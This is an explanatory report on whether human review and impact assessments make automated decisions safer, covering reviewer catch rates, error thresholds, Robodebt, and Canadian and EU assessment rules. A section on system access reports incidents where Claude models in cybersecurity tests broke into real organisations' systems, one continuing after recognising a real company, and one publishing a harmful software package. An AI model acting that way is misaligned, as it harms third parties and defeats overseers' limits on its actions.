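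Outside the experiment, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests, and takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. But an approval rate shows very little about the catch rate, because most requests are probably safe and people should approve those. In the example with 10,000 actions, a perfect reviewer would reject ten, or 0.1%, while users who reject 3% would reject 300.

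The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. They may be more attentive to plans because a plan comes once, before anything has happened, and describes the work in terms of what they asked for. The figure shows that users still disagree with Claude, but not that they catch more of the dangerous plans, since they may reject a plan just because they want something done differently.

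### Where reviewers do better

People caught far more errors in an experiment with a short session and plainly worded requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven on average and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

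Yan's result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. More than a third of the requests in Yan's study were out of scope, so participants could hardly form a habit of approving everything, and 18 prompts gave them little time to get tired. Each prompt also stated in everyday words what the assistant would do and what data, recipient or amount was involved. Some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures may have been informed choices, because people may welcome an action they didn't ask for. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

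Yan found no sign that asking people less often made them more careful, as it should if fatigue were the whole problem. A second group first wrote general rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They mostly chose "ask", and received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. Yet they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they saw, against 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The two groups didn't see exactly the same requests, and Yan later added people to the second group without random assignment. People who had set the rules themselves may have felt that the assistant was already under control.

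*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. This shortfall appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, while combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse.

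A bank's analyst is therefore most useful where they can learn something the filter can't, such as by phoning the customer. An analyst who looks at the same data as a more accurate filter will mostly replace correct decisions with wrong ones. The 1,053-tester study fits this pattern, since the check was much better than the testers, who added only six catches. But the average over 106 experiments doesn't rule out good arrangements, and an organisation can test its own by planting errors and comparing the filter alone, the analysts alone and both together.

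Feedback may also help. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the gain. Green mentions another promising method, having people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. He also cites an evaluation of a tool that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. They worked for the agency that investigates the families and presumably knew things about the cases that the score didn't include.

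### Green's two objections

Lawmakers relied on human reviewers long before anyone tested reviewers on coding agents. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms, including enacted and proposed laws, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings about risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and the remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

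His first objection, that people can't do what these policies expect of them, applies to all three groups. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who clicks "approve". Discretion doesn't guarantee better decisions. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several parts of the United States departed from the algorithm's advice, they often did so to keep people in jail whom it had recommended for release. None of the documents defines "meaningful" involvement, and the usual aids to it are unreliable. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

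The more general difficulty behind these findings is that an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. This argument is weaker where reviewers have information that the algorithm lacks, because they can correct some of its errors even if it is more accurate overall. Green treats any improvement from training and better design as an open empirical question, but he doubts that they can solve the problem entirely.

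A court case illustrates Green's second objection, that requiring human review makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's concerns about accuracy and fairness still apply despite the judge's discretion.

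The survey only partly supports this second objection, because it shows that officials and vendors cite human review when defending a tool but can't show that they would have given up the tool without that review. *Loomis* is better evidence, since the court made discretion a condition. It also doesn't follow that an agency should dismiss its reviewers. A reviewer who stops one dangerous decision in seven does some good, provided that nobody relaxes other safeguards because the reviewer is there. Green himself wants agencies to justify the algorithm and show evidence that the planned human review works before using it.

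### Who takes the blame

When review fails, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

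Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. It was the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. Representatives of all three companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. But he had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concedes that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system. Police leadership had put it into use in a mostly Black city, even though such technology was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

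Some reviewers accept this role willingly. One grader in workshops run by Faas and colleagues thought that somebody had to be responsible for a student's grade and that it couldn't be the AI. But the grader had less than 15 seconds per answer, so even a conscientious person couldn't have checked them all.

Responsibility can nevertheless make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of omission and commission than other participants. The finding supports holding reviewers accountable when they have the time and information to check the machine, but not punishing an analyst who missed a fraud after a manager cut each review to twelve seconds. The analyst can't review any faster,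 and if only the analyst is blamed, the manager has little reason to allow more time.

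## What do people decide when they design an automated system?

A manager who cuts each review to twelve seconds is making a design choice, as is the person who decides which payments analysts review. These choices apply to every later case, which may be one reason Claude Code's users reject plans more often than individual actions.

For most automated systems, people decide seven things in advance: whether to automate the decision, what the system should predict, which data to use as a measure of it, how to weigh one kind of error against the other, what the system may access or do, which of its actions someone can undo, and when it must pass a case to a person. They make some of these choices without noticing, by leaving a default setting in place.

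### Whether to automate, and what to predict

Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that software can make or recommend decisions, guide an official through the facts and the law, or automate only part of the fact-finding. A benefits agency looking for overpayments could use software only to pick out files worth investigating, or could also let it demand the money. The software might pick out files in the same way in both designs, but a wrong match would put someone in debt if the software also issued the demand, rather than just wasting an officer's time.

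Designers then have to turn the purpose into something a computer can calculate. A bank wants to stop fraud, but its filter can only learn to predict something in the bank's records, such as which payments customers later disputed. Fraud that no customer noticed counts as legitimate in those records, so a filter that predicted disputes perfectly would still let it through. If the bank has the filter minimise lost money instead, a theft of 5,000 counts a hundred times as much as a theft of 50, even if the 50 was all the customer had.

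Even when designers choose a sensible target, the available data may not measure exactly that target. A designer who needs a person's income in a particular fortnight but has only the yearly total can use the total as a stand-in, or proxy. This works for someone on a steady salary but not for someone who works only in the summer. Collecting more yearly totals doesn't help, because the proxy is still wrong for people whose income varies during the year.

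### How to weigh a false alarm against a miss

A fraud filter produces a probability, and somebody must decide how high it has to be before the organisation acts. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the answer from the costs of the possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that a person has committed fraud, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Accusing the person has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the accusation is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. If correct decisions cost nothing, accusing is the cheaper choice when

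*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose an agency rates the harm of a wrongful fraud accusation at 2,000 and the harm of a missed fraud at 500. The threshold is then 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 500), or 0.8. Among 1,000 people who each have a 0.8 probability of fraud, 200 are innocent, so accusing everyone does 200 × 2,000 = 400,000 in harm. Accusing no one misses 800 frauds, which does 800 × 500 = 400,000 in harm. Above 0.8, accusing does less harm than doing nothing.

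If the agency valued the wrongful accusation at 10,000, the threshold would rise to 0.95. If it valued a wrongful accusation and a missed fraud equally, the threshold would be 0.5. Elkan notes that standard learning methods use this same threshold to maximize accuracy. A designer who just asks for the most accurate system therefore treats the two errors as equally bad, probably without meaning to.

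Elkan's general version also counts the effects of correct decisions and lets the costs vary from case to case. In his credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these values, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4%. About 96 in 100 of the $1,000 payments just above that threshold are legitimate. If the bank valued the customer's annoyance at $500 instead of $20, the threshold for a $1,000 payment would rise to about 34%.

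Data can't settle whether $20 or $500 is right. An agency can learn from its records how much the average fraud takes and how many wrongly accused people appeal, but not how many missed frauds are as bad as one wrongful accusation. That is a hard ethical judgment because the two errors harm different people. Taxpayers lose the 500, and the accused person suffers the 2,000. An agency that counted only its own expenses might replace the 2,000 with 50, for a letter and a phone call. Its threshold would drop to 0.09, and it would accuse people who were ten times as likely to be innocent as guilty.

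Anyone who sets a threshold for flagging fraud implicitly decides how many missed frauds are as bad as one wrongful accusation. With a threshold of 0.8, that number is four, even if nobody wrote it down. Putting a number on a wrongful accusation may seem absurd, but writing it down at least lets other people dispute it.

Testers can check whether the probabilities are right by comparing old scores with what investigators later established. Elkan points out that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and common type of model, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If only 60% of the people with a score of 0.8 had committed fraud, accusing 1,000 of them would do 800,000 worth of harm and prevent 300,000 worth.

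### What the system can reach, and who can reverse it

Designers decide what a system can reach. An agent with the right password can empty an account, for example, which a model that only scores payments can't do. Somebody then has to make sure the actual set-up matches the designers' decision. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the two didn't match.

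Anthropic had its Claude models attempt simulated break-ins to measure how well they could attack computer systems. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. For most of each run, the models mistook those systems for part of the exercise. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation because the fictional target in that test had the same name as a real company's web address.

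The earliest incidents dated from April, so the fault went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic thinks checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed it sooner. The company calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that interpretation, and the wrong setting explains only part of what happened, since one model identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which a model that was deliberately given internet access took unauthorised actions. Designers therefore have to decide how much access a system gets and what it may do with that access.

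Whether anyone can undo an action matters just as much. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a harmful software package in a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. A stop control would have had the same weakness, because it prevents further damage but doesn't reverse damage already done. When designers can't make an action reversible, they can delay it, as a bank does when it holds a large transfer, or leave it to a person.

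The threshold also depends on how easily a mistake can be reversed. If a bank can lift a mistaken block within minutes, it might rate the harm of that mistake at 20 instead of 2,000. With a missed fraud still at 500, the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.04, and the bank can reasonably block far more payments.

Designers must also decide when the system escalates a case to a person. The same arithmetic gives a starting point. Suppose a review costs 50 and always finds the truth. With the agency's costs of 2,000 and 500, a review is better than doing nothing when *p* × 500 exceeds 50, so when *p* is above 0.1. It is better than an automatic accusation when (1 − *p*) × 2,000 exceeds 50, so when *p* is below 0.975. On these assumptions, every case with *p* between 0.1 and 0.975 should go to a person. That may be many more cases than the agency can review, and reviewers' mistakes narrow the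 range. The agency also has to decide what happens to someone who doesn't reply to its letters.

### How averaging produced false debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom did not owe the money. People who didn't reply to the government ended up in debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how this happened, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from its report.

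Australian benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so that someone without work for a month would get help in that month. But the tax office knew only what each employer had paid a person over a longer period, often the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had for years compared the two sets of figures. When the figures differed, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required more precise figures from the employer. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment.

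The department found many more mismatches than its officers could review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cites an internal email from November 2014 that listed 260,000 people with mismatches for one financial year, when the department could carry out only about 30,000 reviews. The department responded by changing what counted as proof of a debt.

Under the new scheme, recipients got a letter asking them to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't respond, couldn't show what they had earned in each fortnight, or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period. Wherever the average exceeded what a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.

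Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 (a simplified rate), the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, and add a 10% penalty, even though she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging suits students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

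The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters and told officers to direct people to the website. Some letters went to addresses that were years old. They asked about earnings up to five years back, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have expected to average the income of most people in the scheme. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

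### What the lawyers had advised

Lawyers had warned about averaging, the scheme's central error, before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. Some officers at Human Services thought the law allowed averaging. Their legal division, worried about accuracy, suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. A director developing the scheme replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose", according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

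In November 2014 staff also tried the averaging method on data for 2010–11, and it produced an overpayment in 94% of cases. The result was so lopsided that someone should have compared the debts with files that officers had already investigated, though it doesn't show how many of the debts were false.

In February 2015 officials told the responsible ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues at the policy department while the proposal was being prepared, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

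Later advice did not stop the scheme quickly either. In 2017 an in-house lawyer accepted averaging "as a last resort" without citing any legislation or court decision. In August 2018 an outside law firm concluded in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but officials neither obtained a final version nor acted on the draft. The government did not stop relying on averages until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, argue that the best way to reduce the risks of such systems is a strong culture of ethics and accountability inside institutions. This history supports their argument, since better information would have made little difference to officials who ignored or withheld what they had.

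In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The inquiry puts the debts written off at A$1.751 billion, which Carney treats as including the refunds. He puts the total at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. Refunds could not undo the months in which debt collectors had pursued people. Press reports on the scheme's effects included a young man's suicide.

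### Whether a clerk would have caught the error

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said the inquiry's key message was that there should have been a human in the loop. Whether a human would have helped depends on what they were told to do. The department ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, according to its successor, Services Australia. Staff handled those cases, but they too relied on the employer's figure when a recipient didn't answer.

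A clerk with those instructions divides A$26,000 by 26, gets A$1,000 and raises the debt. A colleague who checks the calculation finds nothing wrong, since the division is correct. Reviewing each decision can catch departures from the rule, but reviewers who must accept the rule will approve every false debt it produces.

Before Robodebt, officers protected people because they worked under a different rule. They looked for evidence of what someone had actually earned each fortnight, and averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. The National Anti-Corruption Commission notes that this process apparently overestimated few people's income. Robodebt removed both the officers and the search for evidence, so bringing back the officers alone would have solved little.

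Having clerks apply the wrong rule would still have helped. A clerk who talks to recipients may notice that the debts make no sense and tell a manager, and the inquiry recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programs. Clerks also work more slowly. Officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, whereas from September 2016 the automated scheme sent out 20,000 letters a week. If officers had applied the wrong rule at their old pace, false debts would have built up about one-fiftieth as fast, leaving more time to notice them.

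### Cases that nobody foresaw

A reasonable objection to relying on design is that designers cannot foresee every case. Robodebt is weak evidence for this, because lawyers foresaw the main problem. Anthropic's incidents are stronger evidence, because few people would have predicted that a model stuck in a simulated network would look for the fictional company on the internet and attack a real one with the same name. A reviewer watching that run could have noticed behavior the designers had never imagined.

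Designers can limit the harm from cases they didn't predict by choosing what happens when the system lacks information it needs. In Robodebt, the system raised a debt by default when someone didn't answer the department's letter. Some of these people had moved, and others hadn't understood the letter. If an officer had phoned them instead, the department would not have needed to know in advance why they didn't answer.

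Testing a system on real cases can also reveal situations that nobody thought of. The department had files from about 20,000 investigations a year in which officers had looked into discrepancies. Staff could have run the averaging rule on a few hundred of these files to see how often it invented or inflated a debt. The files covered the most suspicious cases, so the rule would probably have done even worse on the rest. The department also didn't consult outside welfare organisations, which could have told it how irregular many recipients' earnings were. Anthropic could have done an equivalent test by trying to reach the internet from the test machines before letting a model use them.

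As a further protection, an organisation can release a system in stages, starting with a small share of cases and enlarging it only after checking the results. The rarer a failure is, the more cases a stage needs to reveal it. If a failure affects a fraction *q* of all cases, a random stage of *n* cases contains no example of it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a failure that affects one case in 1,000, a stage of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no example. With 3,000 cases the chance falls to 5%. Small stages can therefore expose common errors but often miss rare ones. They also leave everyone outside the stage with the old system, which may be worse.

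Robodebt did have a limited release. The online version started in July 2016, and the last part of the limited release involved around 1,000 recipients. In September the department moved to 20,000 letters a week. A thousand cases would have been enough to expose an error as common as the one averaging caused, but according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, no one had properly evaluated the earlier pilot or the manual version. The department had also put off testing the online screens with users until 2017.

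A stage also has to last long enough for people to discover errors. Many recipients first heard of their debt from a debt collector. At 20,000 letters a week, an error that takes 12 weeks to discover will have affected up to 240,000 people. A sensible release plan therefore specifies, before the first stage begins, which results would stop the expansion and who can stop it.

Some errors will survive testing and staged release. Correcting them requires changing the rule when a single case reveals a mistake. Recipients could challenge a Robodebt debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several tribunal members decided that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department carried out their orders in those cases but kept averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases with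 wider legal significance, and that departments open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Carney concludes that later reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but neglect faults that affect a whole system.

A rule that is correct at launch can also become wrong later. In 2022 the Australian parliament required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling payments. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the agencies failed to update their software, which kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the rule and check it whenever the law or the population changes.

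That person also needs records of which rule produced each decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that, separately from Robodebt, Australian agencies unlawfully spread people's income over more than one payment period from at least 2003 until December 2020. The agencies had known about the problem since October 2020, but when the ombudsman completed a second investigation, they still could not say how many people it had affected or how much it had raised or lowered their payments.

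## How does an impact assessment work, and does it change the system?

Before Robodebt started, officials had legal warnings and alarming results from a trial run, but nobody had to put them in one document for the people who approved the scheme. An impact assessment should give approvers this kind of evidence in one document before a system affects anyone.

### One assessment from start to finish

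Suppose a city receives 100,000 applications for housing benefit a year, and 60,000 of the applicants qualify. The city wants software that compares each application with tax and tenancy records and then approves or refuses it.

Staff first describe how the system will be used, precisely enough for someone to disagree with the description. "Faster benefit decisions" is too vague. A useful description states that the software will refuse applications without a caseworker's involvement, and specifies which records it relies on, how old they are, and what happens when an applicant doesn't answer a letter.

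They then list the people the system may affect, including applicants and the children and landlords who depend on the payment. Staff should also look for people whom the records describe poorly, such as seasonal workers, couples who have just separated and people without a fixed address.

The next step is to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The city can estimate likelihood by running the software on old applications that caseworkers investigated thoroughly. Suppose it wrongly refuses 2% of qualifying applicants, or 1,200 households a year. The error rate may be much higher for some groups. If 6,000 of the qualifying applicants are seasonal workers and the software wrongly refuses 10% of them, they make up half of the 1,200, while the rate for everyone else is only 1.1%. Severity depends on what happens after the refusal. If 5% of the wrongly refused households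 lose their homes before an appeal succeeds, 60 households a year suffer a harm that a back payment won't reverse.

Consultation can correct these estimates. A tenants' advice centre may know that most people never appeal, which would make the number of appeals a poor measure of the city's mistakes. Caseworkers may know which landlords evict tenants after one missed payment. The city has to ask them before it signs a contract, because changes to the design become expensive afterwards.

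Staff then choose safeguards. The city could let the software approve applications but send every refusal to a caseworker. If the software correctly refuses all 40,000 applicants who don't qualify and wrongly refuses 1,200 who do, caseworkers have 41,200 refusals to review. At 20 minutes each, that takes about ten full-time caseworkers. If they catch half of the wrongful refusals, 600 remain. Using monthly instead of yearly earnings for seasonal workers might prevent about 600 wrongful refusals without any review, and the city could do both.

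Someone with the authority to cancel the project must then decide whether to proceed. If cancelling is not a real option, the city is only documenting a decision it has already made. The decision-maker should compare the system's errors with those of current practice. If caseworkers now wrongly refuse 1,500 households a year, a system that wrongly refuses 600 is an improvement. If caseworkers wrongly refuse only 300, the city needs some other strong reason to automate.

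Publishing the assessment lets outsiders check the reasoning. Later, staff compare the forecast with the results. If the city expected 600 wrongful refusals and appeals alone overturn 900 in the first year, it should reopen the decision. It should also do a new assessment when there is a new benefit rule or data source.

### Canada's 106 questions

Canada's federal departments have had to assess new automated decision systems since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this duty covers systems that make or support decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. A department therefore can't avoid the assessment by having an official sign each decision.

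The assessment is an online questionnaire. In the current version, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* dates to May 2026, departments answer 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including whether it serves disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 |
| System, including who built it and who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
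| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact, including on rights, health and income, and whether it is reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data, including personal information and its quality | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

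The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62 of the 77, it may deduct 15% from that score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system gets.

The level in turn determines how closely people must be involved. The government last amended the underlying directive in June 2025. The table shows the requirements in a November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024):

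| Level | Score | Final decision | Expert review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | The system may decide | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person must decide | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | A person must decide | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

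The rule on final decisions was already in the 2023 version of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In this report's terms, Levels III and IV require a human in the loop. At Levels I and II, the draft has people check the system's quality and lets them override its decisions.

If the city's housing system came under these rules and had a raw score of 95, or 56% of the maximum, a person would have to make every final decision. With 62 mitigation points, the score would drop to about 81, or 48%, and the software could decide alone. With 61, the score would stay at 95. For any raw score from 87 to 99, that one-point difference can determine whether a person must make the final decision.

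A system can also get the worst possible answers about impact and type of decision and still be only Level II, because those answers add up to 60 points, or 36%. To reach Level III, it must also score about 27 points for its project, technology or data. Most systems that could ruin someone's life probably score that much, because they process personal information about vulnerable people. But the level combines harm, context and data, so it is a rough guide to whether a decision needs a person involved.

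The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, it means a department that never studied how its system treats disabled applicants could score lower than one that studied this and found a problem. Ten unknown answers worth two points each would lower the score by 12 percentage points. It would be safer to give unknown risks the highest score until someone has investigated them.

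Even a perfect score would not stop reviewers from missing errors, which they often do. Canada relies on a person's final decision where a mistake would do the most harm, but the impact level doesn't show whether that person will notice the mistake. The 2024 draft would help check this by requiring departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use them to correct the system. However, a low number of overrides could still mean that officials weren't checking.

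Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase. They complete it again before launch to check that the answers describe the system they built. They publish the second version online, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### European law and the international standard

A European city that wanted the same housing software would need two assessments. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires one on fundamental rights, and Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires one on data protection.

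Article 27 requires the city to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, and how it could harm them. The city must also describe how people will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk systems, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

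Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, for example when automated profiling leads to decisions with legal effects. The organisation must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and choose measures to address them. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, adds that the organisation should record how far people are involved in the decision and at which stage. The record would show, for example, whether a caseworker sees an application before the software refuses it or only afterwards.

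ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on organising and documenting an assessment of an AI system, but it creates no legal duty.

| | Who must act | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments | At the start of design, before launch and after changes | The public |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Before first use, with updates when the facts change | The supervisory authority, and the public in summary for many public bodies |
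| GDPR, Article 35 | Organisations that decide why and how to process the data | Before high-risk processing, with a review when risks change | Usually only the organisation, or the regulator if a high risk remains |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract or policy requires it | Throughout the system's life | Whoever the organisation chooses |

The city would notify the authority of its Article 27 assessment but wouldn't need permission to start. Under the GDPR, it would have to consult the regulator before starting if its safeguards left a high risk. Neither law requires it to publish the full assessment, so an applicant might never learn that the city had expected to wrongly refuse hundreds of people.

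### What happened to real systems

Judging whether an assessment changed a system requires knowing what the system would have been like without it. Canada's public record rarely allows this comparison because the published assessment is the one from just before launch. For example, the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* contains detailed results for a veterans' mental health benefit, but readers can't tell from the list of safeguards which ones the department would have adopted anyway.

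Some assessments also change little because the system is rated at a low impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a tool that prioritises claims, apparently for unemployment insurance. The tool received a raw score of 30 under an older version of the questionnaire and was placed at Level I, so the department needed no peer review, special training or approval. This may be reasonable for sorting a queue, but the people the tool puts last wait longest for their money.

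The assessments have probably improved with practice. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that IT departments often completed the early ones, and that quality rose when teams brought in other kinds of expertise. Nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration agency, so we know much less about other departments.

The government has also corrected the procedure. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, found that the rules were unclear about when departments had to publish an assessment and didn't require them to publish peer reviews. The 2023 directive requires departments to publish both before launch, although a summary of the peer review is enough.

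Missing assessments are harder to find. According to the OECD, the Canadian government compiled its first register of AI systems from impact assessments, freedom-of-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other sources, so the assessments alone evidently didn't cover every system. Some of the systems without an assessment may not need one because they play no part in decisions about people.

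Few organisations may comply with a rule when they judge for themselves whether it applies. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Many of the others may have used no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the law, and outsiders couldn't tell which. The UK government admitted in July 2020 that it had launched its coronavirus contact-tracing programme without the required data protection assessment.

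Amsterdam developed a model to select welfare applications for investigation, but cancelled it in 2023 after a pilot revealed bias. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes how the city consulted experts and a council representing welfare recipients, and tested the model for bias. An early version wrongly flagged too many migrants, so the developers adjusted the training data. The recipients' council still opposed the project, but the city went ahead with a pilot on real applications, where new biases appeared against other groups.

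The city stopped the model because of the pilot's results; the council's objection alone had not been enough. The city had measured those results before many people could be harmed, and it was still willing to withdraw. If it had assessed the adjusted model only on paper, it might well have launched it.

Lawsuits can also end a system. The UK Home Office used a tool to sort visa applications and maintained that it only allocated them and did not decide them. *When is a decision automated* reports that the Home Office promised in August 2020 to stop using the tool, before a court could hear a challenge to it, and that the full details of the algorithm remain unknown. A published assessment would at least have given applicants an account of the tool without a lawsuit.

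### Can an organisation assess itself?

The organisation that completes an assessment usually wants to use the system, and it also chooses many of the people who check its work. Canadian departments may hire a vendor as the expert reviewer, and they vet the experts themselves. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest that reviewers should disclose. Disclosure helps, but a reviewer who hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient.

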